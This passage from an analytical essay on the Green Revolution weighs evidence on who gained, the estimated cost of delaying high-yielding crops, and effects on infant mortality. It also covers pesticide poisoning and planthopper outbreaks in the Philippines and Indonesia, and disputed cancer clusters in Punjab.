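Critics in the social sciences worried more about who would gain than about the soil. Wolf Ladejinsky had helped to plan Japan's land reform after the Second World War and, according to Walinsky's *Biography of Wolf Ladejinsky* (1977), spent most of the next thirty years working on land reform in Asia. His *Ironies of India's green revolution* (1970) argued that the gains were going mainly to farmers with irrigated land and money for inputs, while landowners raised rents and evicted tenants to farm the land themselves. In January 1971 he told a congress of scholars in Canberra that land reform had failed in most of Asia. He thought it almost impossible by lawful means until peasants voted in their own interest, according to a New York Times report kept in the World Bank's *Ladejinsky, Wolf* archive folder.

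Francine Frankel published work on the rice and fertiliser decisions in 1969 and a book on five Indian districts, *India's Green Revolution: Economic Gains and Political Costs*, in 1971. She expected the widening gap between large farmers and everyone else to break the old ties between landlords and labourers and push the poor towards radical parties.

Clifton Wharton, an American development economist, was less gloomy. In a 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he asked whether the new seeds were a cornucopia or a Pandora's box. His answer, which Time's *The Third World* quoted the following year, was that the change had "caught many unawares" and urgently needed long-range planning. Markets were an immediate worry because Thailand was already finding it hard to sell its rice abroad.

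The FAO's director general, Addeke Boerma, gave the starkest warning in 1970, when he told a world food congress in The Hague that a badly managed Green Revolution might end in "a conflagration of violence", as Time reported. He had some reason to worry. *Asian Drama Revisited* describes how landlords in Thanjavur, in southern India, massacred Dalit farm workers, who were at the bottom of the caste order and had campaigned for higher wages after bumper rice crops. The article links the new farm strategy to this killing and to the Maoist rising at Naxalbari in West Bengal. The link is plausible for Thanjavur, where the two sides were fighting over the harvest, but much weaker for Naxalbari, where the rising began in the spring of 1967, before the new varieties had spread far.

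The political costs did not appear nationally when expected. Indira Gandhi won the 1971 election by a landslide, and *Economic Policy and Political Gains* (1974) suggests that the economic success of the farm policy was one reason. Borlaug cited three studies from India and West Pakistan in which farmers with two to five acres, as well as larger farmers, had gained from the new technology. These studies don't contradict Ladejinsky's account of tenants and labourers, who owned no land.

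Borlaug accepted part of the criticism. In his Nobel lecture he called getting food to people with no money "the great unsolved problem" and left it to economists, sociologists and politicians. He and Oddvar Aresvik asked agricultural economists both to solve the "second-generation" problems of rapid growth and to help start new green revolutions elsewhere. On this view, scientists could go ahead and others would deal with the consequences, but neither Borlaug nor the economists had the power to change who owned the land.

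### Which forecasts were wrong

Swaminathan was right about the direction of most harms but often wrong about their size or speed. Punjab's groundwater has fallen badly, but farmers are still pumping it nearly sixty years later, so his warning of "rapid" exhaustion was premature. Punjab has not become a desert. He expected pesticides to cause illness through residues in food, but the clearest cases have been among the people who sprayed them.

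Swaminathan's forecast of crop disease is harder to judge. No epidemic has wiped out India's wheat, but that may be partly because breeders were working to prevent one. According to Borlaug, the Mexican wheats already resisted more diseases than the Indian ones they replaced. By 1970 India was also releasing new varieties with different resistance. Borlaug took the danger seriously because a leaf blight had spread through American maize that summer. One of Swaminathan's examples, a rice disease in Bengal in 1942, was poor because farmers there had not replaced their local rices with one or two modern strains.

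Other forecasts of the time did worse. The famine the Paddocks predicted for 1975 did not come, and neither did the conflagration Boerma predicted. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *It's a Revolution All Right* reports that around 1971 FAO planners feared population was again outrunning food, and that Boerma had ordered a review of the organisation's plan for averting famine. Borlaug predicted that banning all pesticides in the United States would halve crops and multiply food prices four- or fivefold. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972 but never banned all pesticides, so his forecast remains untested.

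An Indian official in 1970 heard warnings of famine, civil war, crop gluts, poisoning and desertification, often from well-qualified people, and had little basis for ranking them. It is therefore unfair to blame officials for not singling out Swaminathan's 1968 warning, but we can still ask why the government did not measure and limit the things he named, since doing so would have been useful even if he had turned out to be wrong.

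### Research, but few limits

Swaminathan and his admirers disagree about what his warning achieved. In 1995 he said it had led to more work on varied crops, pest management and soil health, and that this work had given India several hundred high-yielding varieties and effective ways of managing pests and soil fertility. In *Shaping science as the prime mover of sustainable agriculture*, Kesavan (2015), of Swaminathan's own research foundation, writes that the warnings "were not heeded".

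Both descriptions are partly accurate. India did set up research, though it is hard to prove that the address caused it. The government did much less to restrain farmers. The Insecticides Act required manufacturers to register their products and dealers to obtain licences, but it set no limit on how much a farmer could spray. The model groundwater law would have required permits for wells in areas that a state chose to regulate. Water is a state matter under India's constitution, and Punjab did not adopt the model law.

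One possible reason is that the warning was vague. Swaminathan named no districts, dates or quantities, so even an official who agreed with him wouldn't have known how many wells were too many. He also blamed "unscientific" use, which made it easy to fault careless farmers while the state kept giving them cheap inputs and a guaranteed price. But the warning about crop disease was just as vague, and breeders were acting on that danger within two or three years.

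Missing institutions also limited the response. A landowner could legally pump whatever lay under the field, and no office in Punjab could refuse a well. The central government created its own department for agricultural research and education only in December 1973, according to *The National Agricultural Research, Education, and Extension System*, and an academy to train research managers in 1976. The physicist C. V. Raman suggested a centre on applied ecology to Swaminathan in 1970, but Swaminathan founded it only in 1988, after winning the first World Food Prize. Yet in 1964-65 the same government had taken less than a year to set up a price commission and a national grain-buying company, which it thought would bring in more grain.

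The priority given to grain best explains the pattern. Breeding for disease resistance protected the next harvest, and research on salty soil promised to bring land back into use. A cap on pumping would have reduced the harvest immediately to save water that farmers might need decades later. In the parts of Punjab where the water table was too high, more pumping even looked like a solution. India was also still raising its targets, and planned to use three million tonnes of nitrogen in 1973-74, two and a half times as much as four years earlier. When the monsoon failed again in 1972, limits on wells became even harder to propose.

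Supply problems could change official thinking where warnings had not. After the 1973 oil crisis made fertiliser scarce worldwide, Subramaniam, again minister of agriculture, opened a symposium in New Delhi on growing more pulses, whose roots host bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. In his *Inaugural Address*, he said the symposium was important because fertiliser was scarce.

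## What the new crops gained and what delay would have cost

A government that held back the new seeds would have given up grain, and with it income and probably lives. The cost of delay is economists' term for the benefits lost when a useful technology arrives later than it could have. Nobody in the 1960s could quantify it. Gollin and colleagues have since made the most ambitious attempt, using harvest records from 90 developing countries.

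Comparing countries that took up HYVs quickly with those that did not fails to isolate the effect of the crops, because the fast adopters may also have had better governments, which built roads and schools at the same time. Comparing one country before and after 1965 has a similar problem, because so much else changed in those decades. The three economists therefore began by comparing crops within the same country.

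### From release dates to national income

The international institutes released HYVs of different crops at different times: wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, cowpeas in 1974, lentils in 1980, sorghum in 1983 and yams in 1990. The order depended mainly on how much breeders already knew. Scientists in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, but had done little on cassava or millet. No one released HYVs of nine minor crops, including buckwheat, taro and the West African grain fonio. So in any given year, most countries grew some crops with HYVs and some without. A drought or a new road would affect both groups, so if yields rose faster in the crops with HYVs, the likely reason was the seeds and whatever farmers used with them.

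Before the releases, yields in the two groups followed the same trend. Afterwards the crops with HYVs pulled ahead, by 9% on average after ten years and 75% after forty. Cereals gained most, about 1.3% a year, against 0.9% for roots and tubers and 0.7% for beans and other pulses.

The economists then combined these rates with what each country grew in 1961 to 1964, before the seeds arrived:

predicted yield = sum over all crops of (crop's share of early-1960s output) × e^(yearly gain × years since release)

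The result is relative to a starting yield of 1. A gain of 1.3% a year compounds to about 80% over 45 years, so a country that had grown only cereals with that gain would reach 1.8. A country that drew half its output from them and half from crops without HYVs would reach 1.4. Using the old crop mix excludes farmers' later decisions, such as switching to wheat because it was profitable, from the prediction. The predicted gain by 2010 averaged 44% across countries and ranged from about 14% to nearly 80%.

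Finally, they tested whether countries with larger predicted gains also grew richer, allowing for the share of their workers in farming. Before 1965, incomes in countries that grew mostly wheat, rice and maize had followed much the same path as incomes in the others. They began to pull ahead about ten years later. In countries where half the workforce farmed, a 1% higher predicted yield went with about 1.4% higher income.

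Income can rise by more than yields because people leave the farm for better-paid work. Families also had fewer children, and the resulting rise in workers per dependant accounts for about a fifth of the income gain. Infant deaths fell, but births fell by more. The population therefore grew more slowly than it would have without the new crops, contrary to the old fear that extra food would simply feed extra people.

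### The price of ten years

| Outcome | Actual | Ten years later | 25 years later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food crop yields, 2010 | US$812 a hectare | −15% | −33% | −49% |
| GDP per person, 2010 | US$7,580 | −17% | −36% | −51% |
| GDP per person in the least developed countries, 2010 | US$2,051 | −19% | −40% | −55% |
| Population, 2010 | 5.3 billion | +4% | +10% | +18% |
| Total GDP, 1965 to 2010 | US$724 trillion | −12% | −23% | −29% |

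Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay in the new crops would have left the average person in the developing world, as it was defined in 1960, US$1,273 poorer in 2010, adjusted for local prices, and the population 223 million larger. The average loss is this large partly because it includes countries such as South Korea and Chile, which have since become fairly rich. The least developed countries would have lost only US$392 per person, but that is 19% of their much smaller average income, a larger share than for the developing world as a whole.

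The ten-year delay would have cost US$83 trillion over 45 years, about one year of world output when the paper appeared. A tenth of that, a rough figure for one extra year of trials everywhere, is more than US$8 trillion. No plausible saving from a slower start comes near that amount, which is the strongest argument for speed in the record.

The authors caution that their figures have considerable statistical uncertainty. For income, the standard error is about a third of the estimate, so the true effect could be well under half the estimate or more than one and a half times it. They think the "never" scenario is implausible because national programmes or seed companies would eventually have bred similar crops, and because it assumes that no other source of growth would have taken over. They also left out effects through world prices and trade, some of the gains in health, and damage to the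 environment.

They chose ten years as a cautious guess at how long those other breeders would have needed if the international institutes had never existed, not as an estimate of how long careful testing would take. Their model also gives a crop the same yearly gain however late it starts, so a country that begins ten years behind stays ten years behind. A late starter might have caught up part of the way by going straight to better varieties, which would make the true loss smaller.

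### A rival estimate of income

*Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries* (Moscona, 2019) found no evidence that the Green Revolution raised national income on average. Moscona used an FAO model that calculates, from soil and climate, the highest yields a place could reach with traditional and with modern methods. The difference between these yields predicts how much each place stood to gain, regardless of who adopted the seeds.

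Across Indian districts, larger gains from the new crops raised farm wages, created farm jobs and improved access to schools and health care. They also led to more unequal landholding, smaller towns and less manufacturing. Across countries, the gains drew land and labour into farming. Income rose in the quarter of countries that traded least in 1960 and fell in those that traded most. Moscona attributes this to open economies specialising in crops and missing the learning that comes with running factories.

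Moscona blamed the disagreement partly on the method in the 2018 version of Gollin and colleagues' paper. That version relied on how much HYV seed farmers planted, and found that ten percentage points more adoption raised GDP per person by about 15%. Adoption may depend on how well an economy is doing, however. The 2021 version used HYV release dates instead, which no single country controlled. This meets much of the objection, but the countries that grew the right crops may also have differed in other ways that only began to matter after 1965.

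Both studies agree that yields rose a great deal. The 17% figure also depends on inferring the effect on the whole economy from those yields, and Moscona's result shows how fragile that inference is. It is probably safer for large countries that traded little, where both studies find that better harvests raised incomes.

### Infant survival

Income is only an indirect measure of welfare, so economists have also studied infant survival. Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues (2020), in *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India*, matched yearly figures on the area under HYVs in each district with birth histories from Indian mothers in two national surveys in the 1990s. An increase of 21 percentage points in the share of a district's land under HYVs at the time of birth cut infant mortality by 0.50 percentage points, from an average of 9.8%.

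The result held among children of the same mother. District death records going back to 1957 show that areas that later planted a lot of HYVs had not been improving faster beforehand. Rural children, low-caste children and those with less educated mothers gained most. Girls gained about half as much as boys, either because newborn boys are more fragile or because parents spent more of the new income on sons.

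The authors admit that they had no clean natural experiment. A state government that gave a district more seed might also have given it more clinics, and the checks reduce that worry but don't remove it. They estimate that a complete switch from no HYVs to only HYVs would save about 24 babies per 1,000 births. India's infant mortality fell by 97 per 1,000 between 1960 and 2000, so even complete adoption would explain only about a quarter of the fall.

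Von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, studied about 600,000 children born between 1961 and 2000 in 37 countries. Village-level records of who planted what rarely exist, so they predicted local adoption of the new crops by multiplying mapped data on the crops grown in each area of roughly ten kilometres square by each crop's national adoption rate. They then tested whether infant deaths fell faster than the national trend in places where predicted adoption rose faster.

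One study estimates that the spread of modern crop varieties by 2000 had reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, which would mean three to six million fewer infant deaths a year by then. Poorer households gained more. As expected, the study found no effect in towns, where a change in nearby fields should matter little. However, the effect in sub-Saharan Africa alone was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and comparing siblings gave smaller, less certain results, although the gain for boys remained.

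The worldwide total is extrapolated from a sample of rural mothers who had never moved. It could be too high, but it could also be too low, because a comparison between villages cannot detect the benefit when cheaper grain helps every family in a country equally. The headline of UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* goes further than the paper, which gives only a tentative estimate for the single year 2000.

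Estimates of the effect differ mostly in size. Von der Goltz and colleagues estimate from their own data that raising adoption from zero to half the cropland prevents 33 to 38 infant deaths per 1,000 births. They put the equivalent figure at 15 for the Indian study and about 45 for the 2018 paper by Gollin's team. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality*, found a much smaller association in rural China between 1954 and 1987, about 0.14 percentage points. That figure measures how much more the better-suited counties gained than the others, not China's total gain. China had also bred many of its own improved varieties before the Green Revolution began.

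These findings undercut Stone's estimate that Borlaug saved roughly no lives, because that estimate concerned only deaths from famine. Better maternal nutrition and slightly higher household income can prevent child deaths even in years without famine. The evidence for this is good, though it cannot support a precise total.

### Less land under the plough

Gollin and colleagues found evidence for Borlaug's argument that high yields spare land. They found that countries with larger predicted gains harvested less land for food crops and less land overall, but added that it may be more accurate to say the area grew less than it otherwise would have.

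Moscona found the reverse, with more land going into farming both across Indian districts and across countries. Trade can partly reconcile the two findings. A district with better seed can sell its surplus elsewhere, so its farmers have a reason to plough more land. A country that mostly feeds itself needs less land once yields rise, and so does the world as a whole, since it has no outside buyers. Land-sparing is therefore most plausible for the world total and least plausible for a place like Punjab, which grew grain for the rest of India. Sparing a forest in one state also does not protect the aquifer under another.

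### Did India's harvest grow any faster?

Stone's objection is about India's total harvest. According to the excerpt GMWatch published, growth in India's food-grain output slowed from 2.8% a year to 1.9% during the Green Revolution. Growth in rice, the most important food crop, slowed from 3.5% to 1.9%. Wheat boomed, but Stone says this was because the government paid more for it and farmers drilled wells, and that they planted less of other crops.

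His own figures vary. Writing in The India Forum four years later, he says that total grain production returned to the same growth rate as before the drought, which fits Varshney's steady 2.7% a year. India's population was growing by 2.3% a year, so production growth of 2.7% meant a little more home-grown grain per person each year, while 1.9% meant a little less. None of the three production figures shows growth speeding up.

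Growth rates like these depend heavily on the years a writer picks. India's growth to 1967 was about 2% a year if measured from the record harvest before the drought, but about 15% if measured from the first drought year. Longer periods reduce the problem, but a good or bad monsoon at either end can still change the result by more than the gap between Stone's two accounts.

Timing explains part of the conflict with Gollin's team, because anyone judging the programme by its first decade or so would miss most of the benefit. They estimate that a crop's yield was only 9% higher ten years after its first HYV appeared, and that most of the gain came later, as more farmers adopted the seed and breeders improved it.

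The larger difference is in what each side assumes would have happened without the new seeds. Stone compares India with its own past, so his argument assumes that the earlier growth would have continued. Some of that growth had come from ploughing new land, and by the early 1960s India was running short of it. Keeping up the old pace then required higher yields, and the HYVs supplied them. Higher prices and more wells would have helped the old varieties too, as Stone says, but because of lodging, fertiliser applied to them would have produced less grain. Gollin's team avoid the problem by comparing crops and countries in the same years, so their method, unlike Stone's, allows for any general slowdown in growth after 1965 that had other causes.

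Stone's account exposes a weakness in the comparison of crops. India guaranteed the prices of wheat and rice and sent fertiliser to them, and farmers moved their best-watered fields out of pulses. The gap between wheat and lentils therefore includes the effect of policy, and part of it may come from lentils losing good land. The country-level results partly address this problem, since Gollin and colleagues found that average yields across all food crops rose in countries where predicted gains were larger. But those results still cannot separate the effect of the seeds from that of the subsidies that came with them.

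Stone asks whether the programme made India's total harvest grow faster than before, and the answer appears to be no. Gollin's team estimate that the developing world would be a good deal poorer if the whole change had come later, though how much poorer is quite uncertain. Both can be right, and neither finding shows whether India was close to famine in 1966. Stone also reports in The India Forum that keeping up the pace took much more fertiliser: Indian farmers used 8 kilograms per tonne of food in 1965 and 44 by 1980.

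### Delay, or a different package

The ethical case for haste depends on the alternatives people had. The evidence favours adopting the package in the 1960s over adopting it ten years later, even if the true loss of income from waiting was only a third of the estimate. But few of the critics in India wanted to wait ten years. Panse wanted fertiliser spread more thinly, and Swaminathan wanted drainage, careful spraying and restraint in pumping.

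Gollin and colleagues did not estimate what the same seeds would have produced with those safeguards, and the ten-year figure can't be used to infer it. The drawbacks would have differed by safeguard. Drains take money and labour at the start but keep land in use. Spraying less, or with less poisonous chemicals, would probably have reduced rice harvests only slightly, because the evidence that more insecticide raised yields is weak. Metering and limiting the pumps would have reduced Punjab's grain harvest straight away, because the new varieties were profitable in large part thanks to water on demand.

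Their figures are based on GDP, so they also don't subtract anything for groundwater depletion. Correcting for this may make only a modest difference for the developing world as a whole, because only some regions are draining their aquifers, but it could make a large one for Punjab, where later harvests depend on the same water.

The infant studies come closer to a net figure. Farmers who planted HYVs also used more fertiliser, so Bharadwaj and colleagues interpret their result as the effect after any harm from farm chemicals in drinking water. On that reading, the package saved lives on balance, and a less polluting version might have saved more. But the studies follow children only to their first birthday and stop with births around 2000, so they miss later harms such as illness among middle-aged crop sprayers and wells that failed in the 2010s.

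Anyone who cites the 17% as an argument against a safeguard therefore has to show that the safeguard would have delayed the seed, and by how long.

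## Pesticide poisoning and pest outbreaks, from the 1970s

Insecticide was the part of the package that rice farmers could have given up with the least loss. In the 1970s and 1980s, heavy spraying also reduced their harvests by turning a minor insect into the worst pest of the new rice.

The brown planthopper is about three millimetres long and feeds on the sap of rice plants. Thorburn notes that the two main 1960s reference books on Asian rice pests did not include a picture of it. When enough planthoppers feed on one plant, they block its sap channels and the plant turns brown and dies, a condition farmers call hopperburn. The insects also spread two viruses that can ruin a crop even after heavy spraying has killed the adults.

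### How spraying bred planthoppers

An unsprayed rice field has its own defences against pests. Early in the season, its water is full of small insects that eat plankton and rotting plants. Spiders, water striders, young dragonflies and beetles feed on these insects, so the predators are already numerous when the planthoppers arrive. One bug taps the rice stems with its antennae to find planthopper eggs, then sucks the eggs dry.

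Insecticide kills the predators but misses the planthopper's eggs, which are laid inside the leaf sheath. Each female lays 200 to 400 eggs, and a generation takes only 22 days. Suppose she lays 300 and half are female. The population holds steady if 149 of her 150 daughters die before breeding. If spraying lets five survive instead of one, numbers rise fivefold every 22 days, or 125-fold in just over two months, well within the life of a rice crop. Entomologists call this pest resurgence, a rise in a pest after spraying kills the insects that eat it. A farmer who found more planthoppers a few weeks after spraying would naturally spray again.

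IRRI first responded by breeding rice that resisted planthoppers. It released six such varieties in 1975 and 1976, but by 1977 a new strain of planthopper was feeding on them in four countries. Spraying speeds up this adaptation because it kills the predators that normally eat most young planthoppers. Any large population contains a few planthoppers that can live on the resistant rice, and without predators those few multiply and replace the rest. Spraying therefore shortened the useful life of resistant varieties that farmers might have used instead of insecticide.

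### Spray on credit

Governments paid for much of this spraying. From 1973 to 1986, the Philippine scheme Masagana 99 lent small farmers money for a package of seed, fertiliser and chemicals. According to Rice Today, the government used the scheme to promote wide and intensive use of farm chemicals. In Central Luzon, one of the country's main rice regions, insecticide use rose from less than 0.1 kilograms of active ingredient per hectare in 1966 to nearly 1 kilogram in 1979, the economist David Dawe reported in Rice Today.

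Credit was only part of the reason insecticide use rose. McCracken and Conway, in *Pesticide Hazards in the Third World*, also mention the new varieties and several outbreaks of pests and disease. By their figures, the value of insecticide used on Philippine rice rose by more than 250% between 1970 and 1974, then levelled off as prices rose and credit became scarce. Dawe adds that farmers feared losing their larger harvests and that insecticide cost only about 2% of the value of the crop.

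Indonesia's scheme, BIMAS, gave farmers less choice. It made the insecticide a condition of the loan. In some areas village officials cut down the crops of people who had not planted the latest varieties, and in others the army enforced planting and fertiliser use. By the mid-1980s the scheme covered more than half of the country's irrigated rice harvest.

Common insecticides in the Philippines in the 1970s were carbofuran, endrin, parathion and monocrotophos. The World Health Organization classes all four as extremely or highly hazardous. Farmers sprayed them in tropical heat, which makes full protective clothing hard to bear.

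### Death records from Central Luzon

Michael Loevinsohn of Imperial College London used local death records from Nueva Ecija, a province in Central Luzon, to study what happened to pesticide sprayers. He published the results in *The Lancet* in June 1987, twenty-one years after IRRI released IR8. According to McCracken and Conway's summary, the death rate from causes other than injury rose by 27.4% among rural men aged 15 to 54 between 1961–71 and 1972–84, while it fell among rural women and children.

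Loevinsohn also counted deaths from conditions that doctors might confuse with poisoning. Endrin causes convulsions that can be mistaken for epilepsy or a stroke, and parathion poisoning can look like heart or lung disease. Deaths recorded as poisoning rose by 247% and deaths from the look-alike conditions by 41%, while deaths from all other causes except cancer fell by about a third.

The timing also pointed to insecticide. Deaths among rural men peaked in August, when farmers sprayed the wet-season crop most heavily. Once most of them grew a second crop, another peak appeared in February, when they sprayed it. In 1982 the government banned endrin. Over the next two years stroke deaths fell among men of all ages, but they fell significantly more among younger men, and only in the countryside.

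The evidence is circumstantial, because death records don't show who sprayed, how often or with what. McCracken and Conway list other possible causes: falling rural incomes, more smoking, the strain of preparing the land and better registration of deaths. Better registration should have raised the figures for women too. Smoking and hard labour could explain a rise confined to men. A second crop also means preparing the land a second time, so the February peak is weaker evidence for insecticide than it seems. Neither smoking nor labour explains the drop in strokes after the endrin ban, though two years of deaths in a few municipalities is thin evidence. The case for insecticide is that it would explain all of these patterns, while each of the other causes explains only some.

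McCracken and Conway also estimated that a similar rise across Asia's rice regions would mean tens of thousands of extra deaths a year. The accepted figure for accidental insecticide deaths worldwide was then 10,000 a year. They called their estimate theoretical, and it depends on farmers elsewhere having used similar poisons in a similar way.

### What spraying cost the farmer

IRRI then examined farmers directly. *Pesticides and Philippine Rice Farmer Health* (Pingali, Marquez and Palis, 1994) describes a random sample of 152 rice-farming households that the institute followed from 1989 to 1991. Staff recorded each household's pesticide use over several seasons, and the farmers had interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Some households used no pesticide and others a great deal, so the team could relate illness to dose while allowing for age, nutrition, smoking and drinking.

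A farmer who used one recommended dose of insecticide a season had a 36% chance of chronic eye problems, rising to 53% at three doses. Herbicides were less poisonous but were linked to skin disease, which affected 12% of farmers who used none and 50% of those who used two doses. Many farmers tied a cloth over the nose and mouth while spraying. Those who did were more likely to have several illnesses at once, probably because they were breathing through cloth that had soaked up the spray.

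The team then worked out what it would cost to restore each farmer to health, including lost working time. For an average farmer who neither smoked nor drank, their estimates follow a simple formula:

health cost in pesos = 1,084 × (1 + doses of insecticide)^0.486

| Way of controlling insects | Doses a season | Health cost (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| No insecticide | 0 | 1,084 |
| Spraying only when pests pass a threshold | 1 | 1,519 |
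| Farmers' usual practice | 2 | 1,849 |
| Calendar spraying | 6 | 2,792 |

Insecticide raised yields a little. Two doses brought in 492 pesos more profit than none but added 765 pesos of health costs, a net loss of 273 pesos. Using no insecticide was the best option, even for farmers who wanted to avoid a bad year. Integrated pest management (IPM) controls pests by protecting their natural enemies and spraying only when needed, usually when pests reach a threshold. Spraying only at a threshold did slightly worse than farmers' usual practice because checking the field took time.

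These costs cover the treatment farmers needed, whether or not they got it. Farmers may have kept spraying because the extra rice came in at harvest, while the damage appeared slowly, as poor eyesight or a cough. The study's sample was small, and farmers who sprayed more may have differed in other ways that affected their health. The cost formula explains only 30% of the variation between farmers.

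Pingali and another economist, John Antle, used the IRRI data to simulate a tax on all pesticides and a tax on insecticides alone, and reported the results in Resources magazine in January 1994. Taxing all pesticides cut the combined cost of growing rice and treating farmers until the rate reached 150%, after which lost yields outweighed the gains in health. Taxing only insecticides improved health almost as much and reduced output far less, because the insecticides were more poisonous than the herbicides and added less to the harvest. A restriction of this kind would not have delayed the new seed.

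The Philippine government banned or restricted several of the most toxic pesticides between 1992 and 1996. Insecticide use in Central Luzon had been falling slowly since the mid-1980s, so the bans can explain only part of the decline. Use had halved by the mid-1990s and later dropped slightly below its level before the Green Revolution. Dawe credits education campaigns and high prices, since insecticide cost twice as much in the Philippines as in Thailand or Vietnam. Farmers in Zhejiang, in eastern China, were applying more than twenty times as much insecticide.

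### Indonesia's ban

Indonesia had acted earlier, after the planthopper outbreak of 1985–86. Officials played down the damage, so its extent became clear only when farmers from President Suharto's home village, Kemusuk, appealed to his brother for help and the national planning agency investigated. In October 1986 scientists from Bogor's agricultural university and the FAO took matchboxes of insects and spiders into the president's office to explain how predators control pests.

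Suharto banned 28 broad-spectrum pesticides, sold in 57 formulations, and left ten brands that were more selective. He also ordered the subsidies phased out and made IPM national policy. He had a budgetary reason too, because the price of oil, Indonesia's main export, had collapsed. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Removal of pesticide subsidies*, a short case study, reports that pesticide applications halved while rice output grew by three million tonnes over four years. The treasury saved more than $100 million a year.

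The same case study calls farmer training critical to keeping harvests up, but the dates suggest it mattered little at first. The first training scheme spent its budget in seven months, reached less than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers it was meant for, and took fewer than a quarter of those it reached into a rice field. Effective training began in 1989. Harvests in the first years after the ban therefore depended mainly on resistant rice and on farmers spraying less, which they could do without training because most of the spraying had been unnecessary.

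The 1989 programme used a new method called the farmer field school. About 25 farmers met weekly in a rice field for a full season, usually with two plots. They sprayed one according to the ministry's guidelines and managed the other based on what they found there. They put netting over rice plants to watch which insects ate which, and added dye to their sprayers to see how much landed on their own skin. The planning agency ran the programme because the agriculture ministry was too close to the pesticide companies.

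Trained farmers went from an average of 2.8 insecticide sprays a season to less than one, with slightly higher yields than other farmers. In Indramayu, in West Java, the ministry wanted to spray from the air during an outbreak of white stemborer, a moth whose larvae eat rice stems. Trained farmers there found that sprayed moths still laid eggs before dying, and that the main flight came after the first heavy rain of the season. The moths live only about a week without young rice, so the farmers delayed sowing their nursery beds until the flight was over. Damage fell below 5%, compared with 25% in neighbouring areas.

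Most of these results come from the programme's own evaluations, and Thorburn was close to many of the people who ran it. The farmers who joined may also have been more motivated than average. But national pesticide use also fell, and planthoppers stopped being a serious problem.

### The relapse

The programme went national in 1993 under the agriculture ministry, with a $32 million World Bank loan. Quality fell as officials tried to meet targets, and some field schools were recorded but never held. More than a million farmers had attended by the time the programme ended in 1999, but Thorburn estimates that this was only about 2% of Indonesia's rice farmers.

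Suharto, IPM's patron, had resigned the year before, and the ministry then deregulated pesticide imports and sales. In a 2006 interview the agriculture minister defended this, saying field schools had already taught farmers to use pesticides properly. He was using the programme's reputation to justify removing controls that had produced much of its success.

By 2012 companies were selling more than 2,700 pesticide brands in Indonesia, and the value of pesticide imports had risen sixfold since 2000. The companies gave shopkeepers bonuses for meeting sales targets and government farm advisers incentives to promote their products. They also gave farmers free T-shirts and the chance to win a pilgrimage to Mecca. The ministry kept the name "field school" for a course of four two-hour sessions that mostly introduced farmers to inputs.

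Planthoppers infested 24,000 hectares of Java's rice in 2008 and 224,000 in 2011, according to official figures. Thorburn blames the extra spraying, but the government had also been promoting hybrid rice, which planthoppers attack readily, and 2010 and 2011 were very wet. Infestation fell to 30,000 hectares in 2012, a dry year when the government was handing out resistant varieties instead of hybrids. Thorburn thinks the losses in the main rice areas approached or passed those of 1985–86. The official count of 36,000 hectares destroyed in 2011 is far below the earlier 275,000, but he believes officials were still under-reporting.

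### Cancer in Punjab's cotton belt

In India the argument about pesticides has centred on cancer in Malwa, the southern part of Punjab. In the early 2000s residents of two villages in Talwandi Sabo, a block of Bathinda district, reported unusual numbers of cases. Thakur, Rao and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemiological Study of High Cancer among Rural Agricultural Community of Punjab*, surveyed 85,315 people in Talwandi Sabo house by house, and 97,928 in Chamkaur Sahib, a block more than 250 kilometres away. Biopsies confirmed 107 cancers in Talwandi Sabo and 71 in Chamkaur Sahib.

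The published article reports age-adjusted rates of 125 and 72 per 100,000, but dividing the cases by the population, with no adjustment for age, gives exactly these figures. The team's original account, which the campaigner Umendra Dutt reposted in *Final Report*, gives 103 and 71, which may be the adjusted rates. If so, the excess is about 45% instead of 73%. Cancer deaths over the previous ten years also differed, at about 51 and 30 per 100,000 a year.

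The cause is much less clear. Farmers in Talwandi Sabo reported spraying a single cotton crop 30 to 35 times, although experts recommended eight to ten, and families stored food in empty pesticide containers. But people there also smoked and drank more. Water samples contained arsenic, selenium and mercury above US limits, though the team took only three samples of each kind of water in each area. The study mainly compared cancer patients from Talwandi Sabo with healthy people from Chamkaur Sahib. Patients were seven times as likely to use pesticides, but that may be only because cotton growers spray more than grain growers. Women made up 80 of the 107 confirmed cases, mostly with cancers of the breast and reproductive organs. Exposure during spraying doesn't explain this well, because men do most of the spraying.

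Cotton also weakens the link with the Green Revolution. Chamkaur Sahib, the area with less cancer, was the one growing wheat and rice.

A later door-to-door survey by the state found 107 cancer patients per 100,000 people in Malwa and 136 in its worst district, Muktsar, compared with 80 nationally, according to India Environment Portal's *Punjab’s cancer rate higher than nation’s*. The health minister blamed pesticides, but door-to-door surveys find cases that hospital records miss, so the gap with the national figure is hard to interpret.

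Cancer registries, which record new cases in a defined area, give a better comparison. Mathur, Sathishkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Incidence and Mortality Across 43 Cancer Registries in India*, report new cases per 100,000 people a year between 2015 and 2019, adjusted for age:

| Registry | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mansa (Punjab's cotton belt) | 49 | 57 |
| Patiala (Punjab) | 56 | 66 |
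| Sangrur (Punjab) | 59 | 66 |
| Barshi (rural Maharashtra) | 40 | 50 |
| Delhi | 118 | 107 |
| Aizawl (north-east India) | 198 | 173 |

Mansa, next to Bathinda, has the lowest cancer rates of the Punjab registries. Rural registries probably miss more cases than those in Delhi, but under-counting would have to be severe to hide an epidemic. *Cancer Incidence and Epidemiological Trends in Punjab* dates the state's first systematic registration to Patiala in 2012, more than forty years after the new wheat arrived, so the rates before heavy spraying began are unknown.

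Newer studies have not settled the question. Samtani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Screening and Pesticide Profiling of Ovarian Cancer*, screened 1,327 older women in Talwandi Sabo each year for three years and found no ovarian cancer. The disease is so rare that a group this size would often have no cases anyway. They then compared 24 hospital patients who had the disease with 42 healthy women. After allowing for education and number of births, patients were about six times as likely to have the insecticide ethion, or a breakdown product of DDT, in their blood. The margins of error run from almost no difference to a thirtyfold one. The team tested for about thirty chemicals, so one or two links could appear by chance. Among farming women, chlorpyrifos was more common in the healthy group.

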